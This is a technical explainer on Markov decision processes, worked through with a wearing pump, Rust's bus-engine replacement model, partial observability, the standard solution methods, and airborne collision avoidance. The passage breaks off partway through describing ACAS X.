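# Markov decision processes for designing agents that advise on or automate decisions

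## What a Markov decision process is

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions with uncertain results. It lists the situations that can arise, the choices available in each, the probability that a choice leads to each possible next situation, and a number for how good or bad each step is. A designer can use the model to compute a rule for acting, or a program can learn one by trial and error. An online textbook chapter from the University of Queensland names robot navigation, deciding where in a mine to dig, patient treatment and vehicle maintenance scheduling as successful applications of MDPs.

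The decision-maker in the model is called the agent. In AI, the agent is usually a program that works on someone's behalf, and its environment is everything outside the program.

### The five parts, and a pump

Formally, an MDP is a tuple (an ordered list) of five things, (S, A, P, R, γ):

- S is the set of states. A state is the description of the situation on which the next decision rests.
- A is the set of actions. Some actions may be open to the agent only in some states.
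- P holds the transition probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R is the reward function. R(s, a) is the number that the agent collects for taking action a in state s, with costs as negative numbers.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, at least 0 and below 1. A reward counts for less, by this factor, with each step of delay.

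Textbook definitions vary in the details. The Queensland chapter adds a starting state to the list and lets the reward also depend on the next state, which is useful when a penalty depends on the outcome of an action.

A water pump that wears out can be Good, Worn or Failed. If it is Good or Worn, the agent either runs it or has it serviced at each step, which could be a week. If it is Failed, the agent must replace it.

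| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | run | 10 | Good (0.8) or Worn (0.2) |
| Good | service | −5 | Good |
| Worn | run | 10 | Worn (0.5) or Failed (0.5) |
| Worn | service | −5 | Good |
| Failed | replace | −50 | Good |

A discount factor of γ = 0.9 completes the model. In one step, for example, the agent observes that the pump is Worn, chooses to run it, and collects a reward of 10. The next state is then Worn or Failed with equal probability, and the agent chooses again from there. A new pump that is never serviced lasts seven steps on average before it fails, five in Good and two in Worn.

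### What the word "Markov" commits the designer to

The name comes from the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied chains of chance events in which only the present link matters for the next one. An MDP carries the same restriction. Given the present state and action, the earlier history makes no difference to the next state or the reward:

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ)

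This is the Markov property. For the pump, it means that a unit that became Worn yesterday and one that has been Worn since spring have the same 50% chance of failing if they run for one more step. That is a factual claim about pumps, and it may well be false, because a bearing that has been grinding for months may be closer to failing than one that has just started.

The usual repair is to put more into the state, for instance the number of steps since the pump became Worn. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that the full recorded history can serve as the state. So a designer can always get closer to the Markov property, at the price of a far larger set of states to compute with. (If nobody can observe the wear directly, the state is hidden and the model needs a further extension.)

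### Why the answer is a policy

The Queensland chapter contrasts MDPs with ordinary prediction tasks, in which a trained model receives an input and returns an output, and the next input has nothing to do with the first. A program trained on vibration readings might correctly give a Worn pump a 50% chance of failing this week, but the maintenance manager still doesn't know whether to service it. An MDP also includes the costs of service and failure, and how servicing the pump today changes its condition, and therefore next week's forecast.

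A contextual bandit falls between a one-off decision and an MDP. The program chooses repeatedly, but its choices don't affect the situations that come next, as when a website picks an article for each of many unrelated visitors. Rawat describes this as repeated one-period optimisation. Modelling an MDP's transition probabilities is unnecessary for such a problem. Whether to treat a real problem this way is partly the designer's decision, because visitors may return to the website and what they read there may change their tastes.

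A fixed plan fails for a different reason. Older planning methods in AI look for a sequence of actions and assume that each action has one known result. Suppose the manager adopts the plan "run, run, service" for a Good pump. After two runs, the pump is still Good with probability 0.64, Worn with probability 0.26 and Failed with probability 0.10. So in nearly two cases out of three she pays for a service the pump did not need, and in one case out of ten she sends a technician to service a pump that has failed and that servicing can't fix.

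The solution to an MDP is therefore a policy π, which is a rule that gives an action for every state. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, written π(s), while a stochastic policy assigns each action a probability in each state, written π(a | s). The pump has four deterministic policies, since there are two choices in Good, two in Worn and no choice to make in Failed.

### Return, value and action value

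To compare policies one needs a measure of how well things go over the long run. The return from step t is the discounted sum of the rewards along one course of events:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Suppose the pump runs for two steps while Good, becomes Worn, runs for one more step and fails, and the agent replaces it on the fourth step. The rewards are 10, 10, 10 and −50. With γ = 0.9, those four steps contribute 10 + 9 + 8.1 − 36.45 = −9.35 to the return.

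The discount factor serves two purposes, and people from different fields disagree about which is the real one. Rawat explains that economists read it as a measure of how much somebody minds waiting. Reinforcement learning researchers often treat it as a setting to tune, because any value below 1 keeps an endless sum finite and makes the standard algorithms converge. Either way, at a discount factor of 0.9, a pump that earned 10 at every step forever would be worth 100, and a cost ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. A manager who cares about the state of the pump in five years should probably ask for a justification before accepting 0.9 per week.

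The return depends on luck, so the comparison between policies uses its average. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state when the agent follows the policy:

V^π(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s], with actions chosen by π

The action value frees the first action from the policy:

Q^π(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a], with actions chosen by π from step t + 1 on

Q^π(Worn, service) is the expected return if the agent services the Worn pump now and follows π afterwards. In Rawat's chess comparison, V is the score of a position for a player with fixed habits, and Q is the score of the position together with the move the player is about to make.

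An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state at once. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so a single policy can do best from both Good and Worn.

### Ten now against five

In the Worn state, running the pump earns 10 and servicing it costs 5. A greedy agent, which considers only the present step, runs the pump because that is 15 better than servicing it.

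Now look one step further. If the agent runs the Worn pump, then on the next step it either has a Worn pump, which it can run for another 10, or a Failed one, which costs it 50. The expected total over two steps is

10 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−50)) = 10 − 18 = −8.

If the agent services the pump first and runs it on the next step, the total is −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4. The greedy choice earns 15 more on the first step, but its discounted total over both steps is 12 lower.

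This calculation covers only two steps, so it doesn't prove that service is the right choice, but it does show how the choice depends on the discount factor and the replacement cost. Over two steps, the options break even at a discount factor of 0.5, and below that the agent does better to run the pump. With γ at 0.9, they break even if a replacement costs about 23 instead of 50. A designer who is unsure about the replacement cost should find that break-even cost more useful than the result that service is better at 50.

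Rawat solves a problem similar to the pump example, in which a bus engine has either low or high mileage. It is a simplified version of a problem that the economist John Rust studied in 1987. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2 and replacing it costs 0.5, so the greedy choice is to keep it, but the optimal policy replaces it. The two action values are both above 4 and differ by only 0.231. A greedy choice can therefore be only slightly worse than the optimal one, and how much worse depends on the numbers chosen for the model.

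### Where the model came from

Mathematicians and operations researchers developed the model some decades before most AI researchers took an interest in it. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, described a game in which several players choose at the same time, and the current state and their choices together determine the probabilities of the next state. Such a game with only one player is an MDP. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call Shapley's model the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley also proved that two players with exactly opposed interests have an equilibrium in stationary strategies, which are rules that depend only on the current state. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits Fink with later extending this result to many players and mixed interests.

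In his 1957 book, as Rawat recounts, Richard Bellman worked out what it would take for a single decision-maker to optimise all ten stages of a process at once, with ten possible settings at each stage. Checking all 10¹⁰ combinations at one per second would take about 2.8 million hours. Bellman avoided this by observing that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to. The Bellman equation expresses this as a relation between the value of a state and the values of the states that can follow it.

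Ronald Howard found Bellman's procedure slow on problems with no fixed end. His 1960 book introduced policy iteration, which evaluates a complete policy, improves it, and repeats until the policy stops changing. A problem with 50 states and 50 actions in each has about 10⁸⁵ possible policies, but Howard's method typically needs only a handful of rounds. One of his worked examples was deciding when to replace a car.

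Both men assumed that the decision-maker knows the transition probabilities and the rewards, an assumption that reinforcement learning drops. In the early 1980s, according to AIwire (2025), Andrew Barto and his doctoral student Richard Sutton began to treat learning from reward as a general problem, starting from observations in psychology and using MDPs as their mathematical foundation. Sutton published his method for learning values from experience in 1988, and Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning, which learns action values, in 1989. The computing society ACM (2024) gave Barto and Sutton its 2024 Turing Award for their work on reinforcement learning.

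### Acting and advising

The tuple does not specify what happens to the agent's choice. In automation, the action takes effect directly. Rawat reports that the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, for example, trained value estimates on records of past trips and then built them into the live system that assigns drivers to passengers. In augmentation, the agent advises a person, who makes the decision. For example, a clinician choosing a treatment has to consider how today's decision will affect later ones, which is the structure an MDP describes. A program could compute a recommendation for each state of the patient and leave the prescription to the clinician.

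The same policy can automate a decision or advise on it. "Service when Worn" could go into a controller that shuts the pump down and books the technician, or into a message on the maintenance manager's screen. The controller always has a Worn pump serviced, so the pump never goes straight from Worn to Failed. If the manager follows the message only half the time and otherwise runs the pump, a Worn pump goes straight to Failed one time in four.

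People are involved at three points. The first, writing the model, is easy to overlook because it happens before the agent exists. Somebody decided that three conditions are enough to describe a pump and that a replacement costs 50. If that figure leaves out the flooded basement, the agent will run Worn pumps too readily, even though its policy is optimal for the costs in the model.

The second point is the human's decision whether to follow advice. Rawat notes that reinforcement learning treats the human, if there is one, as part of the environment. This has a sound mathematical basis that goes back to Shapley's games. When every other player follows a fixed rule that depends only on the state, the remaining player's problem is an MDP. The transition probabilities can therefore account for a manager who ignores half of all service advice at random. But real people are surely more like a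 manager who stops listening after three needless call-outs, and the transition probabilities can account for that only if the state also records the call-outs.

The third is oversight of an agent that acts. The Queensland chapter assumes, "for now", that only the agent can affect a state. An engineer who can switch off the pump breaks that assumption. Once the designer includes her in the model, her interventions become events with probabilities and negative rewards, so the agent's return depends partly on how often she intervenes.

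## Choosing the states, actions and time steps

The pump example listed the states, actions and probabilities in a table. A designer usually starts with a machine, a maintenance log and a manager, and has to decide which facts to include in the state, which actions the agent can choose from and how often it chooses. A solution method can't correct these choices later because it uses only the model it is given.

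### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, cast a real decision in this form. Harold Zurcher ran maintenance at the city bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, he either kept the engine, repairing parts as they broke, or replaced it with one that the company's own shop had rebuilt. Rust had about ten years of monthly odometer readings and replacement records, and he built the model on 104 of the buses:

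- The state is the mileage since the last engine replacement, in 90 bins of 5,000 miles.
- The actions are to keep the engine or replace it.
- A step is one month.
- In a month, a bus stays in its mileage bin or moves up by one or two. For the newer buses, the probabilities are 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01. Replacement sets the mileage back to zero.
- The reward is the negative of the month's costs. Running costs rise with mileage and include the customers lost through breakdowns, and a replacement adds the price of the engine.

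A designer normally writes down the costs and computes a policy. Rust instead started from Zurcher's recorded choices and estimated the costs that would make them most likely, assuming he followed an optimal policy. For the newer buses, where a replacement cost $9,499 on average, Zurcher acted as if monthly running costs rose by $3.75 with every 5,000 miles. At 300,000 miles, that adds up to $225 a month more than just after a replacement. For the buses bought in 1975, the increase was only $1.70 per 5,000 miles. This would explain why Zurcher replaced the newer engines about 57,600 miles earlier, even though each replacement cost about 25% more.

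With mileage alone as the state, the optimal policy is to replace the engine once it passes a single cut-off mileage. Zurcher, however, replaced engines at anywhere from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles. Rust therefore added an unobserved part to the state for things that Zurcher knew but the log did not record, such as a driver's report that the bus was running smoothly, or a workshop with no free bay. Rust needed this addition to fit the data, but it also matters when building an adviser, because an agent that reads only the odometer would give the same advice for two buses with the same mileage even when Zurcher had good reason to treat them differently. This is a reason to leave the decision with him, at least until the state includes those facts.

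### What the state has to contain

The state needs to include every fact that affects the reward or the probability of each next state for a given action. Suppose the pump's log records only whether the pump is running, so that Good and Worn merge into one state, Running. A new pump can't fail in its first week. By the end of that week it is Worn with probability 0.2, so its chance of failing in the second week is 10%. If it survives, the chance rises to 14% in the third week and 17% in the fourth, and approaches 20% after that. The probability of going from Running to Failed therefore depends on how long the pump has run, so the Markov property no longer holds, even though the pump itself behaves as before.

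Here the usual fix is to add the number of weeks since the last service or replacement to the state. "Running for one week" and "running for two weeks" become different states with their own failure probabilities. In Rust's model, mileage likewise stands in for wear that nobody measured. With a cap of twenty weeks, one state becomes twenty, and the designer has to estimate twenty failure probabilities from the same log. Including past readings adds even more states. If the pump has an alarm that is either on or off, its last ten readings have 1,024 possible combinations. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* notes that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features that describe them.

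Data can help determine how much history the state should include. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) presents a statistical test that uses the present measurement to train two programs, one to predict the next measurement and the other to reconstruct the previous one. If the two programs' errors are correlated, past measurements help predict the next one even when the present one is known, so the Markov property fails.

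Researchers applied a test of the Markov property to eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes. Each time step was an hour, the state held blood glucose, carbohydrates eaten and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose, grouped into a few levels. The test rejected the Markov property when the state included one, two or three hours of measurements, but not when it included four. A policy learned with four hours of history had an estimated value of −52.6, the best of the ten lengths compared, against −90.8 with one hour. But two hours gave −57.5 and eight gave −54.9, and with only six patients these smaller gaps may not mean much. According to *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process* (2024), the length chosen by testing one after another does not converge to the true one even with unlimited data, because a test that wrongly rejects 1% of the time will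 still reject the right length 1% of the time.

A designer who wants a finite list of states also has to divide continuous quantities such as mileage into bins. Rust solved his model again with 45 bins and with 175, and the implied replacement behaviour hardly changed. This check takes little effort and is worth copying. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All*, found that Rust's program had rounded mileage the wrong way in months with a replacement, so a new engine always appeared to move up at least one bin. Correcting this changed 27 of 3,864 monthly records for the newer buses but barely changed the cost estimates.

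Binning can also hide violations of the Markov property. In Rust's raw odometer data, a bus's mileage over the previous two months helped to predict its mileage in the next. Rust could no longer detect this effect after binning, which he attributed to lost information, and he carried on with the binned data. A designer should therefore test the raw data before binning them.

### Which actions to offer

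The list of actions must include doing nothing, with its own reward and transition probabilities, because an agent that can only choose interventions will always intervene. For the pump this action is "run", and for Zurcher it was "keep". A Failed pump allows only "replace", which is fine if a spare is always in stock. If delivery takes two weeks, the table needs another row for waiting, with the lost output as its cost.

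The set of actions also limits what an adviser can suggest. Madison's bus company put its older buses on charter trips and quiet routes, where they covered fewer miles. Rust recognised that this was a substitute for replacing engines, but he left it out because a joint model would have been much more complicated and his sample was too small to support one. An agent built on his model could compute the best month to replace an engine, but it could not suggest moving the bus to an easier route, an option that Zurcher had.

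Some actions, such as sending an inspector to look at the pump, change only what the agent knows. They are useful in a model only if part of the state is hidden from the agent.

### How long a step lasts, and how far ahead the agent looks

The agent can't act between steps. With weekly steps, a Good pump never fails before the next decision. If the manager decides only every four weeks and leaves the pump running in between, a pump that starts out Good has failed by the next decision 36% of the time. "Service when Worn" is then a much weaker policy, because the pump often passes through Worn between decisions. But short steps make the chain of decisions longer and reduce the difference between acting now and acting one step later, so it is harder to learn from noisy records. If the agent advises a person, short steps also give that person more messages to read.

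The discount factor has to change with the step. If a reward of 1 arrives at every step, the discounted sum is

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which is why people take 1/(1 − γ) as the rough number of steps that matter. For the pump, γ = 0.9 gives ten weeks, somewhat longer than the seven weeks that an unserviced pump lasts on average. It isn't a sharp limit, since about 35% of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step. The same number has another reading. If the process stopped for good with probability 1 − γ after each step, it would last 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, and the best policy without discounting would be the same as the best policy with it.

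If the designer switches to daily steps but leaves γ at 0.9, the agent looks about ten days ahead, and a breakdown seven weeks away counts for 0.6% of its cost instead of 48%. To keep the old preferences, the designer must set the daily factor to the seventh root of 0.9, about 0.985. The designer must also re-estimate the transition probabilities, because with daily steps a pump can go from Good to Worn to Failed within one week, which the weekly table rules out.

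Data on past decisions may not reveal the right γ. Rust could reject the hypothesis that Zurcher looked only at the current month's costs, and Ferrall's corrected data give the same result. But a monthly factor of 0.98, a horizon of about four years, fitted the records almost as well as 0.9999, a horizon of more than eight centuries. A lower discount factor and a higher replacement cost both make Zurcher put off replacements, so we can't tell their effects apart from the records. Somebody has to choose γ on other grounds, such as the interest rate or how long the company plans to keep the buses.

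The designer also decides whether the task ends. The pump's task goes on indefinitely. Other tasks end at a time that isn't known in advance, such as when a patient is discharged. Designers usually model this with a final state that the agent never leaves and where every reward is zero. Some tasks end on a fixed date, and then the best action can depend on the time left. Suppose the company rents the pump and returns it in ten weeks. In the last week only the immediate reward counts, so the agent runs a Worn pump, whatever it would have done in week one. For a policy to take this into account, the state must include the weeks remaining, which increases the number of states from three to thirty. Unless the reward also includes the condition of the returned pump, the company will probably return it worn.

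### When the agent can't see the state

We have assumed so far that somebody can tell a Worn pump from a Good one, but often the agent has only a reading that depends on the wear. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds to the MDP a set of possible observations and the probability O(o | s′, a) of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The agent also needs a starting belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state.

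After each action and observation, the agent updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum is the forecast probability of reaching s′, calculated before the observation comes in. The agent multiplies it by how likely the observation is in s′, then divides the result so that the probabilities of all the states add up to 1.

Suppose the pump has an alarm that sounds with probability 0.8 if the pump is Worn and 0.1 if it is Good. A Failed pump is obvious without the alarm. One week after the pump was known to be Good, the forecast probability that it is Worn is 0.20. The probability that the pump is Worn and the alarm sounds is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the probability that it is Good and the alarm sounds is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If the alarm sounds, the belief that the pump is Worn is therefore 0.16/0.24, or about 0.67. If the alarm stays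 silent, that belief is 0.04/0.76, or about 0.05. Although the alarm catches 80% of worn pumps, a pump that sets it off still has a one in three chance of being Good, because most pumps are Good at that point.

If the pump runs for another week without failing, there are four possible beliefs:

| First week | Second week | Belief that the pump is Worn |
|---|---|---|
| alarm | alarm | 0.92 |
| silence | alarm | 0.69 |
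| alarm | silence | 0.25 |
| silence | silence | 0.06 |

The alarm is sounding in both of the first two rows, but the chance of failure in the coming week is 46% in one and 35% in the other. A designer who used the latest alarm reading as the state would miss this difference. The belief distinguishes the two cases and summarizes the entire record of readings in one number. It also has the Markov property, since the next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the new observation.

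An optimal policy for a POMDP therefore assigns an action to every belief. Over two steps, running the pump at belief b is worth 19 − 27b on average and servicing it is worth 4. The two are equal at b = 0.56, so the agent should service the pump after a first-week alarm and run it if there was no alarm. Planning over more steps would probably move that threshold, but the best action would still depend on whether b was above or below it.

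Because b can be any number between 0 and 1, a table with one row per state no longer works. With more hidden states, the belief is a longer list of numbers. In the two-step problem, the best achievable value is the higher of two straight lines, and for any fixed number of steps it has the same kind of shape, with more pieces. Each piece belongs to a plan that says what to do after every possible reading. With two actions and two readings, there are 8 such plans for two steps, 128 for three and more than two billion for five. Solvers discard the plans that are never the best for any belief, which is most of them, but exact methods are still practical only for small problems. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve every POMDP exactly. Practical methods compute values at a sample of beliefs and fill in the rest, or plan only from the present belief. *Foundations of Computational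 Agents* describes uncertain sensing as the largest single source of difficulty in building an agent.

Using recent readings as the state is an approximation that takes less computation. Shi and colleagues point out that when part of the state is hidden, no fixed number of past measurements restores the Markov property in general. They suggest switching to a POMDP if their test keeps rejecting the Markov property as more past measurements are included. The pump is an exception because it is certain to be Good after every service or replacement, so the agent needs only the readings since the last one.

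### When information improves and options expire

An agent can often wait for better information, but some actions may no longer be available by then. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, study decisions made in stages, where each stage adds information and permanently removes at least one option. They call the model a maturing Markov decision process. An ordinary MDP can represent the same problem by including the stage in the state, so the paper's contribution is a rule for reducing the number of actions to consider.

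If an action will still be available at the next stage, delaying it lets the agent choose with new information, but the agent may lose something by acting later. If that loss is no greater than the benefit of waiting, the agent loses nothing by considering only the options that are about to expire, including the option to close the stage and wait. If the loss is greater, the agent must also consider some of the lasting options at the current stage.

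The first experiment simulates a shop that restocks from two suppliers. The cheap supplier stops taking orders before an improved demand forecast arrives, and the expensive one stays open. Agents that could order only from the cheap supplier at the early stage earned 132.5 more on test cases than agents that could order from either (95% confidence interval 57 to 213). Both groups used the same learning algorithm and amount of training. In a variant with a small surcharge on late orders, always deferring orders from the expensive supplier ruled out some optimal orders, but agents trained that way still earned more. At higher surcharges they earned less. Removing actions can therefore be worthwhile simply because a smaller set is easier to learn from, even if a few good actions are lost.

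The shorter menu improved the learned policies, but they still did worse on average than conventional planning. In a simulated network of five bank accounts, it raised their average return from −552 to −434. An optimiser that made a new plan from each forecast scored −330 with either menu. The optimiser also beat every learned policy in a ten-account version.

Liu and colleagues also worked with a real cash-management operation of 27 accounts and hourly decisions. Replaying 94 past business days, they estimated that their agent would have earned 8.25% more net income per day than the existing workflow, which included adjustments by staff. The company then deployed a different model, whose recommendations people review. Staff adopted 24% of recommended amounts before deployment and 74% after. Liu and colleagues warn that neither figure proves that revenue rose. Adoption shows only that staff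 found the advice acceptable, and the company could not run a controlled comparison because transfers between accounts affect one another, so it had to switch the whole system at once.

### Finding what the model leaves out

Some omissions follow from the form of the model. Rust's model treats every bus separately, so it cannot represent several worn engines competing for the same service bay, as a referee pointed out to him. He thought this effect was minor compared with another simplification, the assumption that, given the mileage, the unrecorded facts behind Zurcher's choices in one month were unrelated to those in the next. He tested that assumption by checking whether last month's decision helped to predict this month's. For the newer buses it did, so the state was missing something that lasted from month to month, which Rust suspected was permanent differences between individual buses.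 For the 1975 buses he found no strong evidence of a problem.

Automatic checks of this kind are still unreliable. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) proposes a score for how much past observations improve a prediction that already uses the present one. Mysore tested it by adding noise that carries over from one step to the next to simulated control tasks, in 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm. The score should rise as the carry-over gets stronger, but it rose in seven combinations and fell in eight. It failed mainly on tasks with few observed variables, so a low score is weak evidence that a model as small as the pump's is Markov. The score did work in a separate trial on balancing a pole with part of the state hidden, where adding past observations restored the lost performance.

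A designer can also compare the model's predictions with the log. For the 1975 buses, Rust's model predicted replacement at about 288,000 miles on average, and the actual average was 257,000, a fair match given how widely replacements varied. Few buses had reached 300,000 miles, so the log was much less useful beyond that point. One version of the cost function implied that replacements would then become sharply more frequent, another that they would become rarer, and both fitted the data about equally well. Rust showed Zurcher the curves and asked which looked like his own practice. Zurcher picked those that level off at a 7 or 8% chance of replacement per month, and said that monthly maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage. Rust's explanation is that a bus with that mileage has had so many parts replaced that it is unlikely to fail suddenly.

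## Computing the best policy from a known model

The pump has only four deterministic policies, so a designer could compute the value of each and choose the best. Larger models have far too many policies for this, but they have far fewer states than policies, so the usual methods work with the values of the states.

### The Bellman equations

The return splits into the first reward and everything after it: Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁. Take the average of both sides for an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π. By the Markov property, the expected return from the next state s′ is V^π(s′), however the agent got there. This gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

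V^π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′)

There is one such equation for each state. If the manager never services the pump and replaces it when it fails, the equations are

V(Good) = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8 V(Good) + 0.2 V(Worn))

V(Worn) = 10 + 0.9 × (0.5 V(Worn) + 0.5 V(Failed))

V(Failed) = −50 + 0.9 V(Good)

These are three linear equations with three unknowns, and the solution is 40.1 for Good, 6.8 for Worn and −13.9 for Failed.

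For the best policy, the action is unknown too. The optimality equation puts a maximum over actions in place of π(s):

V⋆(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′) ]

The expression in brackets is the optimal action value Q⋆(s, a), and V⋆(s) equals the largest of these values over the available actions. It can't be lower than any of them, because the agent could take that action once and behave optimally afterwards. It can't be higher than all of them, because the agent has to start with one of the actions. Once V⋆ is known, the best policy is to take the action with the highest Q⋆(s, a) in each state.

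The maximum makes the equations non-linear, so ordinary elimination no longer solves them. Three methods do.

### Value iteration

Value iteration starts with any guess at the values, such as zero everywhere, and puts it into the right-hand side of the optimality equation. The result is a new guess, which goes into the right-hand side again. Each pass through all the states is called a sweep.

| Sweep | Good | Worn | Failed | Better action in Worn |
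|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | −50 | run |
| 2 | 19 | 4 | −41 | service |
| 3 | 24.4 | 12.1 | −32.9 | service |
| 4 | 29.7 | 17.0 | −28.0 | service |
| limit | 77.1 | 64.4 | 19.4 | service |

If the values start at zero, then after k sweeps they are the best expected totals over k steps. The first sweep therefore reproduces the greedy choice, and the second reproduces the earlier two-step comparison.

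To see why the sweeps converge, take two different guesses that are never more than d apart in any state. For a given action, a sweep uses only a weighted average of the next states' values, multiplied by γ, so the two results for that action are at most γd apart. Picking the best action can't widen the gap, since two maxima never differ by more than the largest difference between matching options. Writing T for one sweep,

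maxₛ |TV(s) − TU(s)| ≤ γ maxₛ |V(s) − U(s)|.

Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. A sweep leaves V⋆ unchanged, so every sweep multiplies the largest error by 0.9 or less. From a starting error of 77.1, 64 sweeps are enough to bring every value within 0.1 of the optimum. The same argument shows that the optimality equation has only one solution. If it had two different solutions, a sweep would leave both unchanged but also have to bring them closer together, which is impossible.

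The designer doesn't know V⋆, so has to judge the error from the largest change δ in the last sweep. The error is then at most γδ/(1 − γ), and a policy based on the current values falls short of the optimum by at most twice that. These bounds can be very loose. In the third sweep, δ is 8.1, so the bounds are 73 for the error and 146 for the policy's shortfall, although the policy is already optimal.

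The policy settles so early because the errors are almost the same in every state. After three sweeps they are 52.7, 52.3 and 52.3, and adding the same amount to every state's value doesn't affect which action is best. A much tighter bound uses both the smallest and the largest change in a sweep. In the fourth sweep, every value rises by between 4.86 and 5.35, so the optimal value of Good must lie between 29.7 + 9 × 4.86 = 73.5 and 29.7 + 9 × 5.35 = 77.9.

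With n states and m actions, a sweep takes up to mn² multiplications, and far fewer if each action can lead to only a few states. The number of sweeps grows as γ approaches 1. Switching from weekly to daily steps, with γ at 0.985, multiplies the number of sweeps needed for a given accuracy by seven.

### Policy iteration

In each round, Howard's policy iteration solves the linear equations for the current policy, then checks in each state whether a different first action would do better.

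The method starts with the policy of running to failure, which has values of 40.1 for Good, 6.8 for Worn and −13.9 for Failed. Servicing a Worn pump once and then returning to this policy is worth −5 + 0.9 × 40.1 = 31.1, which is more than 6.8, so the new policy services a Worn pump. Servicing a Good pump is also worth 31.1, but running it is worth 40.1, so the new policy still runs a Good pump. The equations for the new policy are V(Good) = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8 V(Good) + 0.2 V(Worn)) and V(Worn) = −5 + 0.9 V(Good). Their solution is V(Good) = 9.1/0.118 = 77.1 and V(Worn) = 64.4, which makes V(Failed) = 19.4. No other first action improves on these values, so the method stops after two rounds with the exact answer.

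If switching to an action once improves on the current policy, switching to it every time is at least as good, so no state's value falls from one round of policy iteration to the next. There are finitely many policies, and none can recur after a strict improvement, so the method must finish. Solving for a policy's values by elimination takes about n³ operations per round for n states, which is slow for a model with 100,000 states. A common compromise replaces the exact solution with a few sweeps that update the values while keeping the policy fixed.

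The two-step comparison also set the break-even points too high. Using the exact values, running to failure is optimal only below a discount factor of about 0.41, not 0.5, and at γ = 0.9 the break-even replacement cost is about 13, not 23. Both are lower because service leaves the manager with a Good pump, which keeps earning after the second step. If the manager estimated the replacement cost at 50 and it was really a third of that, servicing a Worn pump would still be optimal.

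### The linear programme

A designer can also hand the whole problem to general-purpose optimisation software as a linear programme, which minimises or maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities:

minimise Σₛ V(s), subject to V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a

If a set of values meets all the inequalities, a sweep can only lower them or leave them unchanged. Repeated sweeps converge to V⋆, so the original values must be at least as high as V⋆, and V⋆ therefore has the smallest sum. The pump problem has three unknowns and five inequalities, one for each row of its table, and the smallest sum is 160.9. At that solution, three inequalities hold with equality, one for the best action in each state: run when Good, service when Worn, replace when Failed.

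Every linear programme has a second form, its dual, with one unknown for each inequality. Here, each unknown is the discounted number of times the agent takes a given action in a given state. Under the best policy, a pump that starts out Good runs for 8.47 discounted weeks and spends 1.53 in service. With a reward of 10 for each week running and −5 for each week in service, the total is again 77.1. General-purpose solvers are usually slower than policy iteration on large models, but a designer can use the dual to add a limit, such as a cap on service visits, as one more inequality.

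### Why the number of states explodes

All three methods store a value for every state, and the number of states multiplies with each new feature. Ten pumps with three conditions each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. The designer can solve each pump separately if the pumps share nothing, but if they share a single technician, the best action for one pump depends on the condition of the others, and the designer needs the joint model or an approximation to it.

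Continuous quantities cause the same trouble. Describing the positions and velocities of two aircraft takes twelve numbers. A grid with 20 values for each number has 4 × 10¹⁵ states. Using only five numbers would reduce this to 3.2 million. A good choice of state can therefore make an exact method usable, as it did for one of the best-documented public-safety MDPs.

### ACAS X: a table of costs on board

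Large airliners carry TCAS II, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and warns the pilots of a possible collision. A traffic advisory tells the pilots to look for another aircraft, and a resolution advisory tells them how to avoid it, for example by climbing. Engineers wrote its rules by hand over many years. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) noted that nobody could any longer justify some of the rules, and that correcting one part had unexpected effects in others. They proposed modeling an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP and having a computer work out when to alert. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which paid for the work, had begun formal research on a successor, ACAS X, in 2009.

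Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, described the version for airliners, now called ACAS Xa:

- The state has five variables. They cover the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until the two come close horizontally, and the advisory already on display.
- The actions are to stay silent or to issue an advisory. The mildest advisories limit the current vertical speed. Stronger ones tell the pilot to level off, or to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, which may rise to 2,500. An advisory can also reverse an earlier one.
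- A step is one second.
- The transition probabilities describe how the aircraft may move and how the pilot may respond.
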